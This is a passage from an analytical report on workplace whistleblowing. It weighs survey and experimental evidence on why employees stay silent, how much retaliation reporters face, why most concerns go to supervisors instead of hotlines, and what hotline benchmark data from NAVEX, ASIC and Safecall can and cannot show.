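Futility is the most common answer, as Nowers and Terracol would expect. But EY offered one answer about futility and three about fear (career, safety and pressure). Among ordinary employees, the share who chose at least one of those three could be from 37% to 90%, depending on how much the answers overlapped. Fear may therefore be the more common reason, and Gallup's figures for the two reasons are almost equal. People may also be more willing to tell an interviewer that reporting was pointless than that they were afraid.

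Employees who stay silent because they expect no action need to see earlier reports lead to something, while those who expect to be punished need protection. Ignorance of the reporting options is easier to fix. HR Acuity found that only 56% of employees knew they could report anonymously, though nearly all organisations offer it. Those who knew were 1.8 times as likely to report that way, but employees who already intend to complain are also more likely to look up how, so the knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

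Senior staff were more likely to report misconduct in two of these surveys. Kemp reports that 55% of managers and leaders who knew of unethical behaviour reported it, against 39% of other employees, and HR Acuity's figures range from 63% of hourly workers to 97% of executives. But EY found that 43% of board members had withheld a concern about misconduct in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees below management.

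Most of the contradiction comes from comparing different groups. Gallup and HR Acuity give shares of people who saw something, whereas EY's 43% of board members and 19% of ordinary employees are shares of everyone surveyed in each group. Board members see more because information from the whole company reaches them. They were also more likely to have reported something (52%, against 17% of ordinary employees). The ratio of people who had reported something to people who had withheld something was about 1.2 among board members and about 0.9 among ordinary employees, so EY's data do not show that board members are less willing to report.

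The 43% is still worrying, because internal reports are supposed to end up with the board. Among people who had reported misconduct, 65% of board members had felt pressure not to, compared with 50% of ordinary employees. Among those who had stayed silent, 30% of directors and 13% of employees said loyalty to the organisation had held them back. Because only 191 directors and 242 employees answered that question, this is the only difference between the two silent groups in the table that is clearly too large to be chance.

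EY let respondents describe themselves as board members and did not define "board", so the group may include directors of very small firms. It may also include people who click "yes" to most questions, including whether they sit on a board. Two-thirds of the group said they would behave unethically for their own benefit, which is surprising for so many directors to admit.

### What people say they would do

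Because real whistleblowers are hard to find, many researchers describe an imaginary fraud and ask people whether they would report it. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to test how far such answers can stand in for behaviour. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting.

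So a factor that seems important in a questionnaire may matter much less at work. An imaginary case usually comes with clear facts and no consequences. The technician with the altered test results has to decide whether the figures are really wrong, whether colleagues will back up the story, and how to pay the mortgage if dismissed. People can sincerely intend to report wrongdoing and then fail to do it because they misjudged how hard it would be.

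The meta-analysis compared studies of what people intended to do with studies of what other people had done, and the two sets of studies differed in many other ways. *Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) measured both intentions and behaviour in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company. Oelrich asked them whether they had reported it, and asked the others matching questions about an imaginary case. People with an imaginary case were more willing to report than people with a real one had been.

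Contrary to the meta-analysis, Oelrich's main result was that fear of retaliation had a larger effect in real cases than in imaginary ones. Each extra point of fear was associated with a drop of 0.32 on a five-point scale of reporting in real cases, and 0.08 in imaginary ones. Oelrich scored real decisions as either 1 (did not report) or 5 (reported), so a drop of 0.32 means the chance of reporting was about eight percentage points lower.

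That scoring may have produced much of the difference, since only people with an imaginary case could choose the middle of the scale. When Oelrich kept only the firmest imaginary answers and used a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the coefficients for fear were −0.40 and −0.35, too close to tell apart. The fear scale also included a question about whether the company would investigate properly, which is closer to futility. People also reported their fear from memory, and those who had stayed silent had a reason to remember being afraid.

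Both studies suggest caution about the size of any effect found with imaginary cases. Oelrich's results give more reason to trust the direction. In both real and imaginary cases, fear was associated with less reporting, and compliance measures such as training and a code of conduct were associated with more.

### How much retaliation is there?

A survey can establish that 49% of reporters perceived retaliation. To say that reporting caused the harm, we would also need to know how often similar people who kept quiet were treated badly:

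Harm caused by reporting = rate of bad treatment among reporters − rate among comparable people who did not report

Surveys rarely give the rate of bad treatment among employees who saw wrongdoing but stayed silent. In an invented example, if 49% of reporters had a poor review, lost shifts or found that colleagues avoided them, and 30% of silent observers in the same departments had similar experiences, reporting would account for 19 points of the 49. The rate among silent observers could well be high, because misconduct and bad management often go together. Kemp found that employees who knew of unethical behaviour were 2.3 times as likely as others to be burned out, whether or not they had reported it.

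Surveys of perceived retaliation can also miss real harm, since an employee may never learn that a manager vetoed their promotion. A company's survey of its own staff can miss the worst cases because it doesn't reach anyone the company has dismissed. If 15 of 100 employees who report wrongdoing are dismissed in retaliation, and 35 of the remaining 85 perceive milder retaliation, the company will record a rate of 41% when the true rate is 50%. A national survey can reach dismissed employees who found other work, but it will count the retaliation only if it asks about their previous employer.

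A falling retaliation rate is also hard to interpret. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found less perceived retaliation in 2023 than in 2020, but also less reporting. If the employees most at risk of retaliation had stopped reporting, the rate among those who still reported would fall even though no one was safer.

Perceived retaliation is still worth measuring, because employees act on what they believe happened to a colleague. But it is a better guide to employees' fear of retaliation than to actual retaliation, which investigators and courts have to confirm by establishing what the manager did and why.

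Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to a proper comparison in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They studied people who had sued under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. More than a third of employee whistleblowers said in their lawsuits that the company had fired them, about 16% alleged harassment and 10% threats. Only 21% of the cases involved no retaliation.

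These are allegations by employees who sued their employers. Employees whose company fixed the problem and thanked them would have had little reason to sue. The company had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of the cases, which suggests that these employers were unusual, or at least seemed so to the plaintiffs.

The researchers then matched whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same firm. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' annual income was between 7.3% and 8.6% lower than their colleagues', or roughly $5,500 to $6,500. The losses fell mainly on rank-and-file staff. The researchers measured income by the median income of the neighbourhood where a person lived, so a pay cut that didn't make someone move wouldn't show up. They found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble.

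That loss is serious, though milder than famous cases suggest. Dey and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of 17 employee whistleblowers in corporate frauds, 82% of whom were fired, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly. They estimate that a whistleblower under the Act could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 20 years. Someone who uses only an internal hotline runs some of the same risk but gets no such reward.

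### What happens when retaliation costs more

If fear of losing their jobs keeps employees quiet, more of them should report wrongdoing when job loss is less painful. A worker's expected loss from reporting is roughly the chance of dismissal times the harm it would cause. Unemployment benefits reduce that harm without directly changing how a company behaves, so researchers can use them to separate the effect of fear from most other features of a bad workplace.

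Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits. After these increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation was more likely. This is much stronger evidence than survey answers about fear, because it shows what people did when losing their job became less of a financial risk. However, the study concerns complaints to a regulator, and some of the same workers might have preferred to tell their employer.

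*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) examines sexual harassment complaints to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles them, after North Carolina cut unemployment benefits. In July 2013 the state halved the maximum that an unemployed person could draw, from about $14,000 to $7,000. For a worker who saw a one-in-five chance of being fired, the cut would raise the expected cost of complaining by as much as $1,400. The share of complaints with merit rose by seven percentage points from 21%, relative to other Southern states. A complaint counted as having merit if the complainant won a settlement or other benefits, or if the agency found reasonable cause.

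Dahl and Knepper's explanation is that when complaining is riskier, victims with weaker or less severe cases stay silent, so the complaints filed are stronger on average. They estimate that the cut deterred at least 307 complaints, compared with the 778 that workers filed.

The inference is clever but indirect. The total number of complaints hardly changed, which seems to conflict with the idea that victims became less likely to report. Dahl and Knepper, whose paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026, suggest that employers tolerated more harassment once victims were less likely to complain, so the rise in incidents offset the drop in reporting. The estimate of 307 also assumes that none of the missing complaints would have met the agency's standard for merit. Those complaints could still have described real harassment, but the figure is not a count of proven cases that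 went unreported.

Another approach is to penalize employers for retaliation. American at-will employment lets a company dismiss someone for almost any reason, but from the 1970s, courts in one state after another forbade dismissals for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, compared states that adopted this exception at different times and found that workplace injury and illness rates fell by 11–13% after adoption. Unlike a rise in complaints, fewer injuries directly benefit workers, though protecting compensation claims may explain some of the improvement.

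The penalty seems to have been essential. Courts could order employers who broke the new rule to pay punitive damages, which can be very large. Protections passed by state legislatures usually carried smaller penalties and had little effect on average. Injuries fell more where the penalties were heavier. Johnson and colleagues also note that employers face no fines for violating the federal ban on retaliation against workers who make safety complaints.

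Hotline policies often promise that the company will not tolerate retaliation. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment in which explicit promises of this kind had the opposite of the intended effect, perhaps because a list of forbidden reprisals reminds people that reprisals happen. NC State's *Protections, Not Money, Can Boost Internal Corporate Whistleblowing* describes another experiment, in which protection from retaliation did more than cash rewards to encourage internal reporting. Participants in these experiments don't have their own jobs at stake, so neither result settles how employees would respond to a real policy.

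A company can make its promise not to retaliate more credible by checking what happens to employees after they report wrongdoing. It has the records to compare their reviews and assignments with those of similar colleagues, a comparison that surveys lack. In Ethisphere's data on company programmes, 89% of organisations remind managers how to behave during an investigation, 57% later ask the employee who reported about retaliation, and 44% monitor changes in performance reviews or job assignments.

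## Why most concerns go to a supervisor and not to the hotline

Employees who report wrongdoing usually tell someone they already know. Kemp found that half of those who had reported unethical behaviour went to their manager first. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an international association of fraud examiners, asked investigators about whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel. The person they most often told first was a direct supervisor, at 32%. No other recipient, including the board or its audit committee, exceeded 15%.

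Many employees would try more than one route. *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing* (Kaptein 2009, published in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2011) surveyed 5,065 Americans at organisations with at least 200 employees. If they saw wrongdoing, 81% were inclined to tell a manager, 52% to try to resolve it directly and 44% to call the hotline, if their employer had one. People who were more willing to tell a manager were also more willing to call the hotline (a correlation of 0.34), which suggests that few employees think they must choose between the two.

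Supervisors are an obvious choice because they know the work and can often say at once whether something is wrong. An employee can also ask a supervisor a question without accusing anyone, which is harder to do on a form headed "report misconduct".

### What a supervisor does with a concern

Suppose that a colleague, and not the supervisor, had altered the test results at the medical device company. The technician tells the supervisor, who can respond in four ways:

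- **Resolve it.** The supervisor has the batch retested and disciplines the colleague. This is often the fastest remedy, but if nobody records it, the company can't see that the same thing has happened at two other plants.
- **Reframe it.** The supervisor decides that the colleague needs training in record-keeping. A falsified test becomes a clerical error, and nobody checks the earlier batches.
- **Pass it on.** The supervisor tells the quality department or a more senior manager. The account may become milder on the way, because each person has to vouch for something they did not see.
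- **Bury it.** The supervisor promises to look into it and does nothing.

A supervisor with a production target loses time by ordering a retest, so the milder interpretations are tempting. Supervisors can also make honest mistakes, since few have investigated anything before. ACFE recommends training all staff in what to do when someone brings them a suspicion of fraud.

The more managers a concern has to pass through, the less likely it is to reach the top. If each of three managers passes on 70% of serious concerns (an invented figure), only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get there. A hotline bypasses those managers, but only for employees who use it.

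### What hotline statistics leave out

Companies differ in how many conversations with supervisors they log. In NAVEX's data for 2025, organisations that log concerns from every source had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, and those that log only phone and web reports had 1.06. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the difference would mean that about 55% of the concerns recorded by the first group came in by other routes, such as an email or a talk with a manager.

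That subtraction is rough because the two medians come from different organisations. But 41% of all reports in the database arrived by these other routes, even though some organisations don't log them. The share must be higher at organisations that do, so an estimate of 55% is plausible.

Two companies with 10,000 employees each might both receive 236 concerns a year, with one logging them all and the other logging only the 106 that come by phone or web. A director who compared their totals would conclude that staff at the second company are about half as willing to speak up. If the second company's managers started logging the concerns they hear, its report volume would more than double, even if staff raised no more concerns than before. But better supervisors could reduce phone and web reports, because fewer people would need to take a concern further.

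Even 2.36 reports per 100 employees looks low compared with the surveys. By Gallup's figures, about ten in 100 employees reported something in the past year, and about five of them went to their manager first. Organisations that try to log everything may therefore record only about a quarter of what employees raise. The comparison is rough because the workforces differ and Gallup's definition of unethical behaviour includes disparaging a co-worker, which many managers would reasonably deal with on the spot.

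### When employees go past their boss

Employees have the most reason to avoid a supervisor who is involved in the wrongdoing. They may also go elsewhere if the matter seems too serious for a supervisor to resolve, or if they have already told the supervisor and nothing happened.

Kaptein compared employees' reporting intentions with their ratings of the ethical culture at work. With the other ratings held constant, employees who saw their own managers as good role models were more inclined to tell a manager and less inclined to call the hotline. Those who saw senior managers as good role models were more inclined to call the hotline. This makes sense if people use a hotline when they distrust their boss but trust senior managers.

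The finding about local managers is fragile, however. Before the statistical adjustment, employees with good local managers were *more* willing to call the hotline (a correlation of 0.22). People who rate their manager highly tend to rate the rest of the culture highly too, and a regression can't easily separate the effects of ratings that are so closely correlated. The survey also measured intentions, not actual reports.

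*Intentions to Report Questionable Acts* (Kaplan and Schultz, 2007) gives clearer evidence from an experiment. In it, 90 evening MBA students, with more than eight years of work experience on average, read three invented cases and rated how likely they would be to report each one, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). The researchers randomly chose some students who could report only to management or the internal audit department, and had to give their name either way. When the suspect was the observer's own boss, "management" meant the boss's boss. The other students could also use an anonymous hotline run by an independent company. The average ratings cover the 73 students who correctly answered a question about the audit department.

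| Case | Suspect | Tell management, no hotline | Tell management, hotline available | Use the hotline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales counted in the wrong quarter to meet a target | Observer's boss | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Payments to apparently fictitious suppliers | Observer's boss | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Bad test results for a new computer system hidden from the client | Outside consultant | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

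When the boss was the suspect, students who had a hotline rated it half a point above telling management. When the suspect was an outsider, they rated telling management more than three points higher. Only 33 students had the hotline, so the half-point difference could be chance, but the larger one is too big for that.

The cases also differ in other ways. The first two are frauds, while the third rests on an overheard conversation. So we can't tell from the experiment whether people turned to the hotline because their boss was involved or because the matter was more serious.

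### Does anonymity bring in more reports?

Adding the hotline lowered students' average intention to tell management from 5.6 to 4.8 across the three cases. In the two cases about a boss, students with the hotline also rated their intention to use it lower than students without it rated their intention to tell management. Kaplan and Schultz concluded that the hotline lowered reporting intentions across all channels.

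That does not mean fewer people would report, because each person needs only one channel. The average rating of each channel can fall while more people become willing to use at least one. Suppose half the students gave the hotline a 7 and management a 2, and the other half did the reverse. Each channel would average 4.5, yet every student would be extremely likely to report. The experiment is good evidence that a hotline draws some people away from reporting under their own name, but it doesn't show whether anonymity increases the total number who report.

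Students did expect anonymity to protect them. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the personal harm from reporting at 3.7 if anonymous and 6.6 if named. For the accountant who noticed the misplaced sales, the anonymous figure was higher, at 4.8. That accountant had already confronted the boss, who could easily have guessed who called the hotline. Anonymity protects people less when they have already raised the concern informally, as most do.

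The hotline in this experiment was anonymous and run by an outside company, so the results can't separate the effects of the two features. Experiments comparing outside hotlines with in-house ones have produced conflicting results. ProMarket notes that 33 of the companies in Soltes's field test, or 13%, explicitly discouraged anonymous reports.

### People who went to the SEC

SEC figures suggest that most company insiders who win its whistleblower awards raise the matter internally first, although critics feared when Congress set up the awards in 2010 that employees would skip internal channels and go straight to the regulator for the money. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) puts the share of insider recipients who had first raised the matter internally at about 80% in the SEC's 2015 report, about 85% in its 2019 report, 81% in 2020 and more than 75% in 2021. Holland & Knight's *Exponential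 Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) adds that many had done so several times.

Those percentages are easy to overstate. In most years they include people who had told nobody but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about the problem. They also leave out recipients from outside the company. In 2021 about 60% of recipients were insiders, so those who had first reported internally made up roughly 45% of all recipients. The figures also don't separate hotline calls from conversations with a boss, so they can't show how often a hotline failed.

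Award recipients are also unusual. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a tip can earn an award only if it leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC gave awards to 48 people that year and received about 27,000 tips, although two individuals sent about 12,000 of them. Reporting internally can increase an award, so people who hope for one have a reason to report to the company first and to tell the SEC that they did.

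More importantly, as in False Claims Act lawsuits, employees whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to go further. The table uses invented numbers to show why this matters.

| | Good internal channels | Bad internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who report internally | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Problems fixed | 900 | 100 |
| Employees who then go to the SEC | 20 | 180 |
| Employees who go straight to the SEC | 5 | 45 |
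| Share at the SEC who reported internally first | 80% | 80% |

The SEC's figures are good evidence that many insiders try the company before the regulator, but they don't show how often the company fails them. We could see the same 80% whether internal channels fixed nine problems in ten or only one.

The pattern may also have changed. Holland & Knight warned that rule changes in December 2020 could encourage people to go to the SEC first, because the new rules followed the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* decision. The lower figure for 2021 is weak evidence of this, because many of that year's recipients had probably sent their tips long before the change. Platt found that the SEC dropped the figure from its 2022 report without explanation, and the 2025 report doesn't give it either.

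### Is a little-used hotline a failure?

If most concerns go to supervisors, a hotline may get few reports because staff rarely need it. Kaptein describes the hotline as a safety net for wrongdoing that colleagues and managers can't deal with. On this view, its value comes from the few cases where managers are the problem.

Those cases can be expensive. Managers committed 41% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and owners or executives another 16%. The median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners or executives and $50,000 for frauds by other employees. Exposing one typical executive fraud through a hotline could therefore matter as much financially as exposing nine or ten frauds by junior staff.

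NAVEX's data give the safety-net view some support. Organisations with fewer than 0.25 reports per 100 employees have a much larger share of reports about accounting, and a smaller share about workplace conduct, than those with more reports. No category makes up more than a quarter of reports at these low-volume organisations, so they receive at most about 0.06 accounting reports per 100 employees, compared with an average of about 0.07 across the whole database (2.28% of 2.37 million reports, from 77 million employees). They receive less than a twelfth of the average number of reports per employee, but their shortfall in accounting reports may be much smaller.

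However, a typical organisation in this group would have perhaps 0.03 accounting reports per 100 employees, which is still less than half the average. NAVEX also asks whether these organisations have properly explained what their reporting system is for. Some hotlines may receive few reports because they are broken, like the ones in Soltes's field test. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* links higher report volume to fewer fines and lawsuits, which is another reason not to assume a low count is harmless.

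How much a board should worry when its hotline receives no reports about managers depends on the size of the company. Suppose a working hotline receives two such reports a year for every 10,000 employees, again an invented figure. If the reports arrive independently, a company with 10,000 employees has a 14% chance (e⁻²) of receiving none in one year and a 2% chance of receiving none in two, so two years without a report would be strong evidence that something is wrong. A company with 500 employees would expect only 0.1 reports a year and has a 90% chance of receiving none. Its board would learn almost nothing from a year without reports, and would learn more by making test calls and asking staff where they would take a complaint about their own boss.

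## What hotlines receive and how the cases are handled

The largest collection of hotline records belongs to the software vendor NAVEX. Its 2026 figures cover 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025, 82% of them from North America. These are case records, so they don't depend on memory as survey answers do. But they leave out every organisation that uses another system or none, and NAVEX gains when companies believe hotlines work.

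ASIC (2025), Australia's company regulator, does not sell hotlines. For its Report 827, it selected companies mostly at random within quotas for industry, size and listing status, and 134 of them described their whistleblowing programmes for the year to June 2025. ASIC did not verify their answers. Safecall's *Whistleblowing Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) provides a smaller check. Safecall is a British hotline vendor with about 1,200 client organisations, and it counts only reports made through its own phone line, website and email.

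The table sets out NAVEX's main measures for 2025.

| Measure | Calculation | Median organisation | Middle half of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report volume | Reports ÷ employees × 100 | 1.65 | 0.71–4.36 |
| Anonymity rate | Anonymous reports ÷ all reports | 55% | 30–72% |
| Follow-up rate | Anonymous reports whose author returned to the system at least once ÷ all anonymous reports | 31% | 19–42% |
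| Substantiation rate | Allegations that investigators upheld, wholly or partly ÷ allegations that they upheld or rejected | 44% | 28–62% |
| Closure time | Days from receiving a report to closing it (the organisation's median case) | 28 days | 16–51 days |

### Typical organisations and typical reports

NAVEX publishes medians, which companies can use to compare themselves with others, and frequencies, which describe the reports as a whole. For a median, NAVEX calculates a figure such as the anonymity rate for each organisation and takes the middle value, so a firm with ten reports counts as much as a firm with 10,000. For a frequency, it pools all 2.37 million reports. Suppose two firms each receive ten reports, five of them anonymous, and a third firm receives 980, of which 98 are anonymous. The median anonymity rate is 50%, but only about 11% of the reports are anonymous.

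Between 2024 and 2025, the share of all accounting allegations that investigators upheld fell from 61% to 46%, but NAVEX recorded no such fall at the median organisation. A few large organisations probably account for most of the change.

NAVEX's medians for rare subjects can be misleading. It gives 0.61% as the median share of reports about insider trading, but only about 700 reports, or 0.03% of the total, were on that subject. More than 3,000 of the 4,052 organisations therefore can't have received any, so the true median must be zero. NAVEX evidently left out organisations with no reports on the subject. Its 4.3% median for accounting and auditing may be too high for the same reason, so the frequency of 2.3% is a safer guide.

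### What employees report

Of all reports, 47.8% concern workplace conduct, which includes rudeness, harassment, discrimination, disputes about pay and other personnel matters. Another 34.5% concern business integrity, which covers bribery, conflicts of interest, data protection and, at hospitals, the quality of care. Health, safety and the environment account for 7.2%, and theft or misuse of company property for 3.8%. Accounting and auditing, the only subject for which Sarbanes-Oxley requires a complaints procedure, makes up about 2.3%.

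The other sources have a similar mix. Personnel matters make up 54% of Safecall's reports, and 68% of ASIC's companies named workplace mistreatment, disputes or grievances as the wrongdoing people reported most often. Those companies judged that only 39% of disclosures qualified for legal protection, which generally doesn't cover purely personal grievances.

Personnel complaints include harassment and retaliation, so a large share of them in the mix doesn't mean that staff waste the hotline on trivia. A small share of accounting reports doesn't mean the accounts are clean either, because few employees see the accounts. The share also depends on what else is reported, so a wave of complaints about a new shift rota would lower it even if nothing had changed in the finance department. The mix does show how important triage is, because someone has to recognise the one accounting report among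 43 others, and it may arrive as a complaint about a bullying manager.

### The effect of the ten-report rule

NAVEX's median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees is its highest yet, but one in ten organisations receives 0.3 or fewer and one in ten receives 13.6 or more.

Part of this pattern comes from NAVEX's exclusion of organisations with fewer than ten reports a year, which sets a minimum rate that depends on size:

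Lowest possible rate per 100 employees = 1,000 ÷ number of employees

A firm with 10,000 employees needs a rate of only 0.1 to appear in the data, while a firm with 300 needs a rate of 3.3, twice the overall median.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have 300 employees and a true rate of 1.5 reports per 100 employees a year. Each firm would expect 4.5 reports a year. If reports arrive independently, about 17 firms will receive ten or more by chance. NAVEX's sample would include only those 17, all with rates at least twice the true one.

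This helps to explain why staff at small organisations seem to report the most. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees had a median of 3.27 reports per 100 employees in 2025, while every larger size group had a median below 1.4. The small organisations also pull the overall median up to 1.65, above that of every larger group. A company with 8,000 employees and 1.2 reports per 100 may therefore seem to receive few reports compared with the overall median, but its rate is about normal for its size.

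The rule can also hide a decline, because an organisation whose reports fall from twelve to eight drops out of the next year's data. NAVEX illustrates this in its appendix with nine invented values. When the three lowest fall to zero and the analyst discards them, the median rises from 0.5 to 0.55, whereas keeping them would have lowered it to 0.4.

ASIC set no minimum and found the opposite pattern. Among companies with a reporting webpage, the median rate rose from 0.15 per 100 employees at companies with fewer than 1,000 staff to 0.45 at those with 5,000 or more. Overall, 22% of the companies had received no disclosures, but the share was 57% among those with fewer than 1,000 employees and 4% among those with 5,000 or more.

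As with reports about managers, receiving no reports means little at a small company. At ASIC's overall median of 0.22 reports per 100 employees, a company with 300 employees would have a 52% chance of receiving none in a year, while one with 5,000 would have a chance of about one in 60,000. Yet two companies with at least 5,000 employees and four with between 2,500 and 4,999 received none, which is more concerning than the zeros at all the small companies combined.

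### Why the sources give such different rates

NAVEX's median is more than seven times ASIC's, largely because ASIC asked about disclosures through designated whistleblower channels, whereas many of NAVEX's customers also log everyday complaints to managers. NAVEX also excludes companies with fewer than ten reports, which widens the gap. At ASIC's median rate, a company would need more than 4,500 employees to receive ten reports.

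Even a regulator can get such comparisons wrong. ASIC compared its result with a NAVEX median of 2.21 for 2024, which matches NAVEX's figure for organisations that log reports from every route. The median for all organisations that year was 1.57.

Safecall's clients average one report per 365 employees, or 0.27 per 100, through its channels. At one client, the discount chain Poundland, about 20% of all reports come through Safecall. If that share were typical, Safecall's clients would receive about 1.4 reports per 100 employees by all routes, close to NAVEX's median, but one retailer is weak evidence of what is typical.

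Industry rankings differ between sources. In ASIC's sample, the median rate for mining companies was nearly twelve times that for healthcare companies (1.41 against 0.12). Among Safecall's clients, healthcare staff report slightly more than mining staff. ASIC's figures come from ten mining companies and eleven healthcare companies, so a few unusual firms could have produced the gap. Technology shares last place in Safecall's list of 28 industries, with one report per 1,000 employees. Safecall says that legal and financial firms also send few reports, but that fraud, regulatory breaches and governance failures feature more prominently in them.

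### Gaps in practice

Many of ASIC's companies lacked basic parts of a reporting system:

- 36% had no dedicated reporting webpage and 20% had no hotline;
- 25% gave staff no regular training on the programme;
- 14% had made nobody responsible for protecting people who report;
- 30% did not review whether the programme was effective; and
- 58% had not asked staff for their views on it in the past year.

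Companies without these practices tended to receive fewer disclosures. Among companies with 5,000 or more employees, the median disclosure rate was 0.45 where staff had recurring training, 0.19 where they were trained only on joining, and 0.05 where they had no training. ASIC concludes that well-informed and confident employees are more likely to speak up. That is plausible, but companies that repeat their training probably also look after their hotlines in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison also divides only 53 companies into three groups, so some groups are small.

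Companies that let an outside provider receive disclosures had higher disclosure rates, but the difference nearly disappeared once ASIC controlled for which reporting channels they offered. Outside providers often run the webpage and hotline, and these channels may matter more than the provider's independence.

### Anonymous reports

A high anonymity rate could mean that staff are afraid, or just that the company has made anonymity easy. The rate varies widely with how people report. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 71% of web reports are anonymous, compared with 50% of phone reports and 3% of reports made in other ways, mostly in person.

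The share of Safecall's reports made anonymously rose from 47% in 2019 to 56% in 2025, while the share made through the web rose from 30% to 71%. In 2025, 63% of web reports and 49% of phone reports were anonymous. Those two groups account for the whole 56%, so hardly any email reports can have been anonymous. If the 2025 rates had applied to the 2019 mix of 30% web and 56% phone reports, about 46% of all reports would have been anonymous (0.30 × 63% + 0.56 × 49%). The move to the web could therefore explain almost the whole increase, even if people using each route became no more fearful. But some people may have chosen the web because they wanted to stay anonymous.

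The follow-up rate matters because an investigator can question an anonymous reporter only if that person comes back. NAVEX's median rose from 26% to 31% in 2025, still below its 2019 peak of 36%. At a typical organisation, about seven in ten anonymous reporters never return. Some have lost interest, some have lost their login details, and others have nothing to add. The rate counts any return visit, so a reporter who logs in once to check for news raises it as much as one who supplies a missing document.

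### How long cases take

Whether cases took longer to close in 2025 depends on the measure. The middle organisation's closure time rose from 21 days to 28 when NAVEX used each organisation's median, but was 42 days in both years when it used the mean.

The median can rise from 21 to 28 days while the mean stays at 42 if the quickest cases take longer and the slowest take less time. For example, five hypothetical cases might take 1, 1, 21, 60 and 127 days in the first year, and 14, 20, 28, 56 and 92 in the second. Something similar seems to have happened among NAVEX's customers. The share of organisations with a median under ten days fell from 21% to 11%, and the share with a median of 100 days or more fell from 12% to 8%.

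Record-keeping may explain part of the change. Same-day closures jumped in 2024 and fell back in 2025, and NAVEX warns that many such cases are still open in another department. If companies stopped marking referred cases as closed, recorded closure times would rise even if investigations took no longer. NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) finds that the increase occurred only among organisations based in North America, where the median closure time rose from 19 days to 26.

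A short closure time can reflect an efficient investigation or a superficial one. The companies in ASIC's study took 49 days on average to close a case. The four that averaged less than three weeks upheld only 15% of disclosures, while the slower groups upheld between 26% and 33%. Four companies are too few to establish that fast investigations are superficial, but the difference gives boards a reason not to reward speed alone.

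### What happens after a finding

In NAVEX's data, about a third of the reports that investigators upheld led to discipline, about 18% to someone leaving the organisation, 10% to training and 7.1% to a change of policy. The organisation took no action in 13.7% of cases, rising to 35.9% at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees.

Organisations took no action on 22.4% of the safety and environmental reports they upheld, compared with 6.2% of those about misuse of company property. Some hazards, such as spills, may have been cleared up before the case closed. But the gap is also consistent with companies pursuing losses to themselves more firmly than risks to other people.

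These outcomes don't show whether the harm stopped. Companies also seldom pass their findings to regulators. Only 11 of ASIC's 134 companies had referred anything from their programme to a regulator or the police during the year, which surprised ASIC because so many are in highly regulated industries.

### How much a substantiation rate can show

NAVEX considers a higher substantiation rate generally a good sign because it suggests that staff know what to report and investigators do their jobs. A low rate could come from mistaken reports, weak investigations or hostile managers. A very high rate may mean that staff report only what they can already prove.

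The formula also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose investigators receive 100 anonymous reports, uphold 17, reject 33 and close 50 for lack of information. They also receive 100 named reports, uphold 45, reject 45 and close 10. The formula gives rates of 34% for anonymous reports and 50% for named ones, which match NAVEX's actual medians. But investigators would have upheld only 17% of all the anonymous reports, compared with 45% of the named ones. The numbers closed for lack of information are hypothetical, and the real ones would be worth requesting from any company.

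The *Journal of Management Studies* retracted James Hunton and Jacob Rose's paper on an experiment with 83 audit committee members, which had seemed to show directors neglecting anonymous allegations (*Retraction*, 2015). Nobody should rely on its findings, including as evidence that prejudice against anonymous reports explains their lower rate.

Substantiation rates also differ by subject. Investigators upheld 74% of allegations about misuse of property, 48% about incivility, 45% about harassment, 32% about discrimination and 16% about retaliation. A stock count can prove a theft, but to confirm retaliation an investigator has to establish why a manager gave someone a bad review, and the manager can usually offer another reason. The company also has a motive not to find retaliation, because such a finding can expose it to a lawsuit.

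Retaliation claims make up only 1.2% of reports, although 49% of reporters in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey perceived retaliation. At most about two reports in 1,000 end with a finding that someone retaliated. Standards also seem to vary by region. JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures* reports that organisations in Europe upheld 32% of retaliation claims in 2024, compared with 17% in North America, though the European figure is based on far fewer cases.

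Companies vary just as widely in the share of disclosures they uphold. The companies in ASIC's data upheld 24% of qualifying disclosures on average. Of those with at least five such disclosures, about a fifth upheld 10% or fewer, and about one in eleven upheld half or more. The average was 39% where the legal team investigated and 26% where the personnel department did. Lawyers may receive stronger cases, or they may investigate them better.

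### Who decides that a report is true

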